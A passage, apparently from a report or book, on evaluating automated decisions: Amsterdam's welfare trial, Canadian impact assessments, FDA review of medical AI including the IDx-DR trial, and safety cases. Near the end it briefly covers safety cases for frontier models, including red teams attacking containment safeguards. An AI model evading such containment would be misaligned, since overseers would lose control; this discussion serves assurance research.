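The reversal may reflect a distribution shift, because officials had picked out the people in the file of past investigations, and those people may differ from applicants in general. Chance may also have contributed, because a trial of 1,600 applications contains few wrongly flagged people in each group. The city did not have to settle the cause before stopping, because the system had failed at its main purpose.

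The work beforehand was still valuable because it revealed a bias that the developers could correct before anyone was wrongly investigated, and it gave the welfare council a chance to object. But it could not show whether officials would do better with the system than without it, which only the trial measured. Neither the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* nor the 2024 draft requires such a comparison before launch, though both require departments to develop processes for testing the system and monitoring its results.

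### Early warning or box-ticking

The best argument for assessments is that they make people think about harm while the system is still easy to change. A benefits office that had to list its claimants' needs during the design stage might realise that some of them use interpreters, and include their files in the test. Without the assessment, the office might not discover that it had left them out until a tribunal case two years later.

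Assessments can also bring in people the designers would not have consulted. San José, California, tested software that searched pictures of its streets for potholes, illegal dumping, and tents and vehicles where people were living. Data & Society's *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* describes work with the city's privacy office on an assessment process in which community organisations could respond to the pilot and influence its scope. The Canadian department, by contrast, consulted nobody outside the federal government about the Employment Insurance system.

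Publication also helps. Because the Canadian department had to publish its answers, anyone can see that it gave two incompatible ones about its system's connections. A lawyer for an underpaid claimant could ask in court what the promised spot checks had found. If the department had never carried them out, the assessment would be evidence against it.

Critics are also right that the assessment can become a box-ticking exercise. An official with a deadline can answer six questions with one paragraph, and Level I does not require outside review. Departments also have a reason to answer optimistically, since lower risk scores mean fewer duties. Closer peer review and penalties for false answers would help. But even an honest assessment would not give the office an error rate, so it is best used to decide what to test. An office would be misusing its Level I rating if it offered it as proof that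 its decisions were lawful.

### The Validity Case

Mukundan and colleagues propose a different document, called a Validity Case. The institution would have to state each claim it relies on, support it with evidence, and limit its use of the system to what the evidence supports. It would also have to specify who answers challenges, who can suspend the system, and which changes require new evidence.

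Mukundan and colleagues illustrate this with an employer whose model predicts which applicants will stay for a year. Managers treat a low score as a sign of poor diligence, and the employer wants to reject low scorers automatically. This involves three claims: that the model predicts who will stay, that a low score reveals something about character, and that rejecting low scorers improves recruitment. Good results on past employees support only the first, and only for people like those the employer used to hire. The employer would have to withdraw the claim about character, and it could not reject anyone automatically until it had evidence about its actual applicants and the effects of the policy.

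An assessor could reach four findings, each with its own consequence. The examples in the table apply them to the benefits office.

| Finding | Consequence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The claim has no defensible meaning | Reformulate or withdraw it | A score for "unreliable character" |
| The claim makes sense but lacks evidence | Get evidence, narrow the use or do not rely on it | The system matches past decisions that nobody has checked |
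| The evidence supports a limited use | Allow only that use, and monitor it | The system accepts clear hospital cases, and officials decide the rest |
| The evidence contradicts the claim | Suspend the use and reconsider past decisions | Spot checks show that it refuses valid excuses that interpreters wrote down |

Canada's scoring lets a department offset a serious risk with points for unrelated safeguards, such as a good audit trail. Mukundan and colleagues explicitly reject this kind of averaging, because strong evidence on one question should not hide a serious weakness on another. They also set no universal accuracy threshold. The assessor would decide how much evidence to require by considering how severe and reversible the errors are, who suffers them, and what the alternatives are.

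A Validity Case would have suited Amsterdam well. Before the trial, the city had some evidence that Smart Check could recognise applications worth investigating, but none that using it would improve on officials' choices. Under the proposal, an authority could approve a controlled trial with safeguards for applicants to find out, without approving the system for general use. The trial's results would have led to the fourth finding.

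The proposal is new, and Mukundan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that it works. It would cost more than a questionnaire, because the assessor needs expertise, independence and access to the evidence. Assessors might also disagree about how much evidence is enough, which is partly a question of values. Busy officials could fill in a Validity Case with as little thought as any other form. Mukundan and colleagues want researchers to study whether assessors reach consistent conclusions and whether decisions improve. A government could begin by giving the same system to two separate teams of assessors and comparing the uses they would allow.

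## Approval of medical AI

A company that wants to sell AI for diagnosing or treating American patients usually has to satisfy an outside regulator first, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whereas Canadian departments assess their own software. The FDA can demand test results, ask for more and refuse the product. Of the four official procedures, FDA review comes closest to requiring a measured error rate before use. How much a company has to prove depends on which of three legal routes it takes.

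### Three routes to market

Most AI devices take the 510(k) route, in which the company must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. The two devices must have the same intended use. If the new device's technology differs, the difference must not raise new kinds of questions about safety or effectiveness, and the company's data must show that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. For software that reads scans, those data often come from stored images and a panel of radiologists, without new patients.

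Comparing a new product with an already approved one, its predicate, saves a lot of work when the predicate is good and the change is small, but small losses in accuracy can add up over a chain of comparisons. Suppose reviewers accept a product whose tumour detection rate is 2 percentage points lower than its predicate's, because a test on a few hundred scans can't reliably detect so small a difference. If this happens five times in a row, with each new product compared to the last, the fifth product's detection rate is 10 points lower than the original's. Reviewers can prevent this by also requiring every product of that type to meet a fixed minimum detection rate.

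If a new type of device has no predicate and its risk is low or moderate, the company can use the De Novo route. It has to show that the general rules for all devices, together with any special rules that FDA writes for this type, give "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness. Reviewers weigh the probable benefits against the probable risks. If FDA agrees, the special rules bind later products of the same type, and the new device can serve as their predicate.

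The highest-risk devices, including many that keep people alive, need premarket approval. The company has to supply enough valid scientific evidence, normally including clinical trials, to give reasonable assurance that its device is safe and effective. The company can't rely on the device's similarity to another product.

The statute sets "reasonable assurance" as the legal standard but specifies no error rate, so FDA and the company have to turn the standard into numbers for each new type of device.

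### The IDx-DR trial

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR through its De Novo route. It was the first AI system in any field of medicine that the agency allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the image. The software looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Early treatment helps, but fewer than half of Americans with diabetes had their eyes examined as often as doctors recommended. With IDx-DR, staff at an ordinary clinic could photograph a patient's eyes and find out within minutes whether the patient needed a specialist.

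*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the study behind the decision. The study enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy at ten primary care sites between January and July 2017. The camera operators had never photographed eyes before and received four hours of training, so the trial tested the system under conditions close to those of its intended use.

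The reference answers came from a specialist reading centre in Wisconsin. Certified photographers took a second set of pictures, which covered more than twice as much of the retina and showed depth. Three expert readers graded them without seeing the software's output, and the majority decided. Because the experts had better pictures than the software, they could find disease that was invisible in the software's images.

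#### Thresholds fixed in advance

Before the trial, the researchers agreed with the FDA on what would count as success. The trial had to rule out a sensitivity (the share of diseased patients that the software finds) below 75% and a specificity (the share of patients without the disease that it correctly clears) below 77.5%. The researchers also set higher target rates, which they used to decide how many patients they needed.

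| Measure | Result | 95% interval | Rate to rule out | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% | 75% | 85% |
| Specificity | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% | 77.5% | 82.5% |

The software found 173 of the 198 patients with more than mild disease and cleared 556 of the 621 without it. The percentages in the table differ slightly from these counts because they include statistical adjustments. The software missed one of the 38 patients whose disease threatened their sight.

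The trial by Abràmoff and colleagues established that the system's sensitivity is above 75%, which is what they had set out to test. They describe the sensitivity as exceeding 85%. Their estimate does, but its confidence interval extends down to 81.8%, so the true rate could be below 85%.

#### How far the result carries

The main result excludes 73 of the 892 people who completed the trial. The reading centre had no complete grade for 40, and the software rejected the images of the other 33. The researchers recalculated the results as though the software had been wrong about all 40. Sensitivity fell to 80.7%, but the interval, from 76.7% to 84.2%, still excluded 75%. Ten of the 33 people whose images were rejected had disease, but a clinic can refer such patients to a specialist because it knows the software gave no result.

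The study's recruitment may also have inflated the software's measured sensitivity. Halfway through, the researchers began looking for people with high blood sugar because they needed more patients with eye disease, and 101 of the 198 patients with disease joined this way. The researchers corrected the specificity for this but not the sensitivity. If those 101 had more advanced disease, which is easier to see, the software could miss more cases among ordinary patients than it did in the study. The researchers found no significant link between blood sugar and sensitivity, which is somewhat reassuring.

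The reference answers for the main result also had a gap, because they relied on photographs alone. Retinal scans, which reveal swelling better than photographs do, showed swelling at the centre of the retina in 19 patients. The readers had identified only six of them from photographs. The software flagged 16 of the 19. When the researchers added the scans to the reference answers, sensitivity was 85.9%, so the gap made little difference in this case.

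An almost identical version of the software had found 97% of diseased patients in a laboratory dataset. The experts who graded that dataset used the same images that the software analysed, and these were probably better than images taken by a clinic's newly trained staff. A regulator that accepted the laboratory figure would have expected the software to miss 3 of every 100 patients with disease, but in the trial it missed about 13.

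Among the 500 analysed patients whom the researchers had not recruited for high blood sugar, about 19% had more than mild disease. In 1,000 such patients, software with the trial's error rates would detect about 169 of the 194 with more than mild disease, miss the other 25, and refer 75 people without it to a specialist. These errors are tolerable because the specialist examines everyone before treatment, and most of the patients missed should get another test the following year. The same error rates would be much less acceptable if the software started treatment itself.

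IDx paid for the trial and is listed among the authors' affiliations. To guard against interference, a separate firm locked the software before the trial and kept the results from IDx until the end. The FDA also wrote special rules for later products of this type, which require companies to report intervals and not to treat several images of one patient as independent without good reason.

### What companies have shown since

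The IDx-DR trial measured whether the software detects disease. It did not follow patients to find out whether more of them kept their sight, which also depends on whether they go to a specialist and whether treatment works. A study in *PLOS Digital Health* (2026) counted 1,357 authorised AI devices and found that researchers had measured patient outcomes for only three.

That is a very small share, but many devices don't need such a trial. If software measures the width of an artery as accurately as a radiologist does and nothing else about the patient's care changes, a study of accuracy may be enough. An outcome trial matters more when a device changes what clinicians do. A sepsis alert, for example, can save a life only if somebody responds to it, and it can also distract a nurse from a sicker patient.

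Published evidence about accuracy is also often limited. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) examined the public summaries of 691 devices. Almost half of the summaries did not describe the study design, and about 95% gave no demographic information. FDA's reviewers may have seen more than the summaries contain, so these omissions do not prove that the evidence was missing. But a hospital deciding whether its patients resemble those in the test usually has only the public summary.

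*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) matched 950 authorised devices with the FDA's recall records. It found 182 recalls of 60 devices, most often for errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

Early recalls are a reason to suspect that testing before release missed faults, but the study can't show that better trials would have prevented them. Most of the recalled devices had no clinical trial, but neither do most AI devices that companies have never recalled. The 43% share of early recalls is also partly an effect of timing, since a device released last year can't yet have a recall in its third year. Recalls are also a poor measure of harm. A careful company may issue one to correct software before anyone is hurt, while a worse product stays on sale because nobody has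 noticed its mistakes.

Some companies do much more than the minimum. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, report three prospective studies of a rival to IDx-DR, with more than 1,200 patients in total. The successor to IDx-DR uses a cheaper handheld camera that takes one image of each eye instead of two and covers less of the retina. The smaller view could easily have hidden disease, so the change warranted a test on new patients. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* reports that the system's makers tested it at eight primary care sites in 2023, and publicly registered the study's endpoints and statistical methods about four weeks after enrolment began.

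### Change control plans

A predetermined change control plan lets FDA approve future changes, and the tests for them, as part of the original application. Applying again each time a company wanted to support a new camera or retrain its software would delay improvements. Plans appeared as early as 2020, some years before Congress explicitly authorised them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) allows plans on all three routes and recommends that each have three parts.

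1. A description of the changes. A maker of eye software might list "accept images from camera B" and "retrain on additional images of the same disease". "Improve performance" would be too vague to review.
2. A method for developing, testing and releasing each change. The maker might promise to photograph 200 patients with disease and 400 without it on camera B, get reference answers from an outside reading centre, and release the update only if the 95% interval for sensitivity stays above 80%. To pass, the software would have to find at least 172 of the 200.
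3. An assessment of the effects. Camera B may show less of the retina, so the maker would explain which disease the software might miss, how the test would reveal this, and how two changes might interact.

If FDA authorises the plan and the new version passes the agreed test, the maker can release it without another application. If the version fails, the maker can't release it under the plan. An important change that the plan doesn't list, such as detecting glaucoma as well, needs a new application. A listed change also needs one if the maker departs from the agreed test in a way that matters. Minor corrections that could not significantly affect safety or effectiveness don't need an application, with or without a plan.

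This plan is a good answer to the problem of the army's photograph software, which kept changing after its review. Reviewers don't have to decide whether each version is "new", because they have already decided what evidence a version needs. However, the plan depends on the quality of its tests. If a maker tried ten unsuitable versions, each with a 2.5% chance of passing by luck, there would be a 22% chance that at least one passed. A careful reviewer would therefore limit the number of attempts and require new test patients for each.

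Small losses could also build up over successive updates, as they can in a chain of predicates. If the plan allows each update to be 2 points worse than the one before, five updates could make the device 10 points worse, so the plan should require the maker to compare every version with the one FDA originally reviewed. By law, a competitor that uses the device as a predicate must already compare its product with the version FDA reviewed, not with one the maker changed later under its plan.

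### FDA's ideas for generative AI

IDx-DR takes four photographs and gives one of three outputs: disease, no disease, or images too poor to judge, whereas a medical chatbot accepts anything a patient might type and can give an unlimited number of answers. In August 2026 FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that invites comment on a possible approach to evaluating devices that use generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images or other content. The paper is not guidance, and it leaves open whether FDA would need new legal powers.

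#### Autonomy and consequences

The paper grades each function of a device on two scales. The first measures how independently the function acts. Its lowest level is giving general information, followed by telling someone what to do, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. The second measures how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output.

*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares applications to FDA, gives the discussion paper's examples of how risk varies. Advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy carries little risk, but advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain carries a lot, even though the software only gives advice. Software that prescribed antibiotics by itself for confirmed strep throat would be less risky than software that started clot-dissolving treatment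 for a stroke.

A company can't reduce a device's grade by adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction. It also can't consider only the first message, because a conversation may begin with general information and end with an instruction. The paper also treats excessive caution as a fault. A chatbot that sent everyone with a headache to hospital would never miss a brain haemorrhage, but it would fill emergency rooms with people who didn't need emergency care.

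Grading a device on these scales still requires judgement. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) complains that a company and a reviewer could place the same device differently, and asks for objective criteria with worked examples. The Chamber has an interest in keeping the rules light because its members would have to follow them, but the criticism is fair. Covington adds that the FDA's paper does not explain how much evidence each position on the scales would require.

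#### Benchmarks and clinical confirmation

Evaluation before release would have two stages. The first, benchmarking, runs the device through large sets of prepared tests. Innolitics lists ten elements in four groups.

| Group | What the tests would examine |
|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies, keeping to the intended task under manipulation, and admitting uncertainty |
| Clinical proficiency | Medical knowledge, asking the right questions, calculating doses, and explaining clearly |
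| Generalisability | Consistent answers to reworded questions, and similar results across accents and patient groups |
| Agentic skills, where relevant | Planning safely, noticing when a tool has failed, and stopping for human approval before an irreversible step |

The company would have to test the finished product, including its instructions and safeguards, because these can change how the underlying model behaves. Any person or language model marking the product's answers would have to be independent of both the company and the model's developer.

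The second stage, clinical confirmation, would test the device with real patients or in realistic conditions. The paper discusses five forms of confirmation, and the last column of the table gives a weakness of each.

| Form | What happens | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The device processes stored information from real patients | How patients would answer its questions |
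| Shadow deployment | The device runs during ordinary care, but staff don't see its outputs | How staff would respond to it |
| Standardised patients | Trained actors present symptoms to the device | Patients who are more confused or less forthcoming than the actors |
| Clinician adjudication | Clinicians judge the device's work on real cases | Mistakes that the clinicians would also make |
| Prospective study | Researchers try the device on new patients, sometimes in a randomised trial | Harms too rare to appear among the participants |

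FDA would not require a prospective study for every device. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, considers the five forms of evidence reasonable and notes that they are already used for other kinds of device. It is harder to decide how many patients each form needs and what counts as passing, and FDA has asked for advice on both.

Whether a device passes also depends on what it is compared with. The law firm WSGR lists several comparisons that FDA is considering, including an established reference answer, a panel of clinicians who represent the standard of care, typical performance in practice, and the care that patients would get without the device. A device can pass on one of these and fail on another. In the group of 1,000 patients above, suppose half see an eye specialist who detects 73% of disease, the best of three results for specialists that Abràmoff and colleagues cite.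 The specialists would find 71 of the 194 people with disease. If every patient had the software's test instead, it would find 169. Software that detected only 60% would be worse than a specialist at detecting disease, but it would still find 116 people, so patients could be better off with it.

#### Less proof before release, more checks afterwards

The FDA is also considering whether to "accept greater premarket uncertainty" if a company monitors its device closely after release. The company might repeat the benchmarks on a schedule, have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and look for signs that performance has declined.

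Innolitics strongly supports this, because a trial tests one version on one population, while monitoring can reveal faults nobody predicted. It also has a commercial interest in the idea, since its clients would spend less before earning any income. Under the earlier formula for approving a system, monitoring reduces the harm from a wrong approval, so a regulator can reasonably approve with less certainty.

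How far monitoring after approval can replace a larger trial depends on how quickly it would catch a fault. Suppose a chatbot holds 50,000 conversations a month and fails to recognise an emergency in 1 of every 1,000. If clinicians review 200 random conversations a month, they have an 18% chance each month of seeing at least one of these failures. They would need 15 months for a 95% chance, and by then the chatbot would have missed about 750 emergencies. Such monitoring is a good substitute for a larger trial when mistakes are common or easy to reverse. To catch rare, serious mistakes, the company would have to review every conversation that mentioned chest pain, for example, and find out what happened to the patients.

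The FDA's past decisions suggest it may be cautious. Lenz notes that the agency has suggested a similar exchange before but has been reluctant to make one. In April 2026, it refused to exempt some radiology AI from premarket review, partly because of the limits of monitoring after release (*FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*, Becker's Hospital Review).

Monitoring also has to cover changes that the device's maker did not choose. Many products use a general-purpose model from another company, which may update it without asking the device maker. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes FDA's request for ideas on detecting such updates. FDA has also suggested that model developers could voluntarily give it confidential information that device makers could refer to. But a developer that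 earns little from medicine may not do so. A contract that locks the model version and requires notice of changes would probably protect patients better.

#### Responses

*GenAI*, by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, described the more than 500 comments received by then as offering competing advice. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing hospitals and doctors want developers to bear responsibility for safety and performance, because developers are best placed to evaluate their products. Developers are best placed to evaluate the model itself, but they can't see whether a hospital has put the alerts on a screen nobody watches, so hospitals have to provide some of the evidence.

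FDA has not yet turned the paper into guidance. Covington expects this could take months or years. It notes that FDA's main guidance on earlier medical AI came several years after the agency's 2019 discussion paper on the subject.

### Licensing software like a doctor

The FDA's two stages are modelled on the training of doctors, who sit exams, practise under supervision and face further checks throughout their careers. Examiners can't test a doctor on every patient she might meet, so they test her on a sample and infer how she would handle the rest. Regulators would have to test a device that accepts open-ended questions in the same way.

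There is some evidence that doctors' licensing exam scores predict how well they treat patients. Norcini and colleagues (2014), in *The Relationship Between Licensing Examination Performance and the Outcomes of Care by International Medical School Graduates*, compared exam scores with deaths in about 61,000 hospital stays for heart attacks and heart failure. A score 20 points higher, roughly one standard deviation, was associated with a 4% lower risk of death. The relationship is useful but modest, and the study covered only doctors who had passed. These doctors had also completed medical school and years of supervised work, so the exam was not the only evidence that they could treat patients.

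A language model can pass the same exam without having most of the abilities that people who pass usually have. A doctor who knows how to treat meningitis can almost certainly also notice that the patient has stopped answering. The models in the experiment with 1,298 people also had the medical knowledge, but it did not help users who left out something important.

Another reason for doubt is that a model may reach the right answers in ways that depend on the form of the exam. In a 2025 study, *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi and colleagues replaced the correct choice in 68 exam questions with "None of the other answers". The accuracy of six models fell by 9 to 38 percentage points. People would probably lose some marks too, and today's models are much stronger than those six. The models built to reason at length lost the least accuracy, so the problem may have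 shrunk since. But a high score on the original questions would not have shown which models were sensitive to the change.

The Chamber of Commerce objects to the word "competency" for a similar reason. It wants FDA to test specific tasks, such as gathering information or recognising when a patient needs urgent care, and to avoid implying that a device has general competence. This would make the claims easier to test, and FDA could treat most of its ten elements this way. Even narrow tests would still require inference, because "recognising when a patient needs urgent care" covers thousands of conditions, which patients describe in many different ways.

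A regulator can test software more thoroughly than by giving it the same 300 questions as a medical student. It can test the software on 10,000 cases in an afternoon, repeat each case ten times, and run it in shadow mode for months without endangering anyone. However, while a doctor is still the same person a month after passing an exam, a supplier may have replaced the model by then, and the test results may not apply to the new one.

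The most useful part of the comparison with doctors is supervised practice. A hospital gives a new doctor more independence as senior colleagues see her work, and doesn't let her operate alone just because of an exam result. The comparison also raises a legal difficulty, because American states license doctors while the FDA regulates products. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job.

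### Two narrow permissions

Authorities have already allowed some AI systems to do small parts of that job. In December 2025, the FDA cleared UpDoc through the 510(k) route. UpDoc's language model talks to patients, but a fixed procedure sets the dose according to a physician's instructions. Innolitics stresses that the FDA did not clear an autonomous AI physician.

Much of the proof is easier if fixed software calculates the dose and the model only handles the conversation with the patient. Suppose a physician's instruction is to add two units of insulin if a patient's morning blood sugar has been above a certain level for three days, and to stop if it falls below another. Engineers can test the software on every combination of readings, or prove mathematically that it never exceeds the maximum dose. But if a patient says, "It was one-eighty, no, sorry, that was yesterday, today it was seventy,"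 and the model passes on the first number, the software would calculate the wrong dose. The model also has to detect when the patient mentions feeling faint. Tests should therefore concentrate on wrong numbers and missed warnings, which are much easier to define than good medical judgement.

Some evidence suggests that this kind of arrangement can help patients. In a 2023 randomised trial, Nayak and colleagues gave 32 adults with type 2 diabetes either ordinary care or a voice assistant that adjusted their insulin under a clinician's protocol. Those with the assistant typically reached a suitable dose in 15 days, while those in ordinary care typically had not reached one after eight weeks. The trial was too small to measure rare harms, and a modern language model may make different mistakes from the older assistant.

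Utah's permission gives the software more freedom, but in a safer area. Since 5 October 2026, a state-approved pilot has allowed an AI from Nolla Health to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review describes the conditions in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The AI may choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

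On FDA's two scales, UpDoc has little independence in a matter where a mistake could be serious, while Nolla's AI will gradually act almost alone where most mistakes would cause a rash. Both permissions are sensible because each limits one of the two sources of risk, but they produce different evidence. UpDoc's safety depends on a boundary that should stay in place however well the model performs, while Nolla's in Utah depends on a record that grows as supervision decreases.

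If the physicians found no mistakes in the first 100 patients, the upper bound on the error rate would be about 3%, and after 500 patients without a mistake, about 0.6%. Such results would be decent evidence about common errors, such as choosing too strong a cream, but weak evidence about rare ones, such as treating a skin cancer as acne, which might not occur once in 500 patients.

The physicians' approval is also an imperfect test of whether the AI prescribed correctly. A physician who sees a reasonable prescription already filled in will tend to accept it, even if she would have chosen another. The state could ask physicians to write their own prescriptions for some patients before seeing the AI's, and have a dermatologist judge any differences without knowing which prescription was the AI's. It could also telephone patients a month later to ask whether their skin had improved. Above all,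 it should decide in advance how many serious mistakes would send the AI back to the previous stage. Otherwise, reaching the 101st patient is not evidence that the AI prescribed well for the first 100.

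## Safety cases

After a year of Nolla's acne pilot, Utah might have physicians' approvals, a dermatologist's blind review and the results of phone calls to patients. Someone would still have to explain why this evidence, taken together, justifies letting the software prescribe alone. A safety case is that explanation, written down so that others can check it for mistakes.

### The parts of a safety case

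Suppose a landlord claims that a lift can safely carry eight people. The evidence is that a cable of the same type held five tonnes in a test. The argument is that the cab and eight people weigh less than two tonnes, and that a cable loses less than half its strength between inspections. The context is a block of flats where an engineer inspects the cable every six months. A known reason for doubt, which engineers call a defeater, is that tenants sometimes use the lift to move pianos.

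Without the argument, a reader would have only the cable's certificate and would have to guess why five tonnes was enough. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) therefore distinguish a safety case from a collection of useful information or a checklist of good practice. They also put the burden of proof on the developer, so the reader should assume a system is unsafe until the argument shows otherwise.

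The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the 1957 fire at the Windscale reactor, according to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025). Instead of relying mainly on detailed rules, regulators set a goal, in effect a standard, and the operator had to argue that its plant met it. Other British industries followed, including offshore oil after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988 and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. The UN's new rules for fully automated driving also require manufacturers to write a safety case.

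Nobody has shown conclusively that safety cases prevent accidents. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that industries adopted them because they seemed sensible. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider them effective, but people who have spent months writing a safety case may not judge its value impartially. Better evidence would be hard to get because serious accidents are rare and industries usually change many things at once after a disaster.

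### A case for the benefits office

The same structure can support claims that aren't about safety, and engineers then call it an assurance case. Mukundan and colleagues' Validity Case is closely related. The benefits office wants to use it to argue that its system's decisions are lawful.

That claim is too vague to argue for, and no official could promise that it holds for every decision. The office might define it to mean that a competent official could defend at least 99% of the decisions, that claimants had a fair chance to explain themselves, and that legally irrelevant facts made no difference. The remaining decisions, at most 1%, would still be unlawful, and those claimants could still appeal. The context would be the operating conditions the office has tested, the law as of a stated date, and one named version of the software.

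The table gives five supporting claims, with invented evidence for each.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Known reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The reference answers reflect the law (**weakest link**) | Three lawyers judged 2,000 files separately, and a senior lawyer reviewed their disagreements | The lawyers never spoke to a claimant, and all had learned from the same manual |
| The system seldom departs from those answers | 12 errors in the 2,000 files, for an upper bound of just under 1% | Files written by the same official resemble one another |
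| Next year's cases will be like the test cases | Similar results in a three-month trial on incoming letters | The trial took place in spring, and a tribunal could change the law |
| Irrelevant facts do not affect decisions | Changing the postcode in 300 files changed no decision | Testers tried only the facts they thought of |
| Claimants get a fair chance to explain | Records show that the system asked for missing documents and allowed time for a reply | Some claimants may not have understood the request |

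The office then has to argue that these claims are enough to show that the system's judgement meets the legal standard. If the reference answers are right and the system seldom departs from them, it made few mistakes in the test. If next year's cases are similar to the test cases, it should make few mistakes for future claimants too. The claims about irrelevant facts and fair procedure cover legal duties that a correct answer alone doesn't satisfy.

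Writing out the argument can also reveal a gap. Nothing in the table shows that the statute lets the office leave these decisions to software. If the statute doesn't allow it, every decision the system makes is unlawful, however accurate the system is. The office's lawyers could probably settle this by reading the statute, but testing the software would not have exposed the gap.

The claim about the reference answers is the weakest because most of the other evidence would look the same if that claim were false. If the manual had made the lawyers too harsh on people who forget appointments, an equally harsh system would pass both the test and the trial. The office should therefore spend its next month interviewing refused claimants, even though testing another 2,000 files would be easier.

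### How confidence shrinks

Suppose the office is 95% sure of each of the five claims, and its doubts about them are independent. The top claim depends on all five, so the office's confidence in it is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. With ten such claims, it would be about 60%. To be 95% sure of the top claim with five claims beneath it, the office would have to be about 99% sure of each.

The 77% is how sure the office should be that the top claim is true, not the share of the system's decisions that are lawful. If the office has to be more than 90% sure before it approves the system, it could be 95% sure of each supporting claim in the safety case and still have to refuse.

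Suppose the office is only 70% sure of the reference answers. Its confidence in the top claim falls to 57%. Raising its confidence in each of the other four claims from 95% to 99% would bring the top claim to 67%, and even certainty about all four would bring it only to 70%. Raising confidence in the reference answers to 90%, with the other four still at 95%, would bring it to 73%.

Multiplying the confidences gives the wrong answer if the doubts are connected. If a single mistake, such as misreading the statute, would make all five claims false, and nothing else would make any of them false, the office can be 95% sure of the top claim. If no two claims could be false together, the five doubts of 5% add up to 25%, and the office can be 75% sure. If the office doesn't know how the doubts are connected, it can say only that its confidence should be between 75% and 95%.

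### When evidence shares a flaw

The arithmetic is different when several pieces of evidence support the same claim, because one can make up for a failure in another. Suppose the reference answers are too harsh, and each check the office might run has a 20% chance of missing this. If the checks fail independently, two will both miss it 4% of the time.

But suppose half of each check's misses have a common cause. In 10% of cases, the manual misleads everyone who carries out a check, and the remaining misses are independent. The table shows the probability that every check misses the problem.

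| Number of checks | Independent failures | Half the failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.0% |

After the second check, more checks of this kind are almost worthless. The office could ask a hundred lawyers who had learned from the manual and still have a 10% chance of missing the problem. Hospital records would be much more useful, because the manual doesn't influence them.

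Connected failures therefore help the office when it needs every claim to be true, because it is exposed to one rare mistake instead of several. They hurt when it relies on one check to catch what another misses, because a shared mistake removes most of the benefit of having a second check.

All of these percentages are judgements, so an office that wants a high total can choose high inputs. The percentages are more useful for finding the claim that limits the total than for publishing the total itself.

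### Proposals for the most capable AI models

An AI company has a harder task than the benefits office, because its general-purpose model might do almost anything for almost anyone. In one of the first full proposals for such models, Buhl and colleagues sketched a safety case whose top claim is that each year the model has less than a 1 in 10 million chance of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. By the rule of three, showing this by counting would take about 30 million years of use without such an event.

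In Buhl and colleagues' sketch, the developer argues instead that the model is unable to cause such harm, even if it tries. The developer lists dangerous abilities, tests the model for them, and allows a margin for a year of improvements in how people use the model. Once improvements exceed the margin, the developer has to write a new case. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch as an illustration and do not claim it would be sufficient.

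Once a model is able to cause a harm, its developer can no longer argue from inability and would have to argue that safeguards would prevent the harm or that the model would not try to cause it. In 2024 AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, began planning detailed sketches of such arguments for models more advanced than any that existed then. It acknowledged that nobody could yet write full safety cases for them, partly because the arguments depended on unsolved research problems.

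In one type of sketch, a red team, whose job is to defeat the safeguards, attacks the system meant to contain a model. If the team fails, that is evidence that the safeguards work, but AISI points out that the strength of this evidence depends on the team's ability and incentives. The benefits office would have the same problem if it paid students by the hour to look for wrongly refused claimants. The students might find none because they would be paid the same however carefully they looked.

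Habli and colleagues, from the University of York, think a safety case should cover much more than the model. Their BIG argument (balanced, integrated and grounded) connects four smaller arguments. If the benefits office used a general-purpose model, one would cover the model's general risks, and another its performance at judging good cause. A third would cover the whole arrangement, including the letters, the officials and the ways of correcting mistakes. The last would cover ethical trade-offs, such as whether to demand claimants' medical records so the system can decide more accurately.

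A safety case that covers the whole arrangement is more likely to reveal problems like the one that led a Waymo car to pass a stopped school bus after a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer. It would also be longer and require more kinds of expertise. The BIG argument is a plan for connecting evidence, so the office would still have to produce it.

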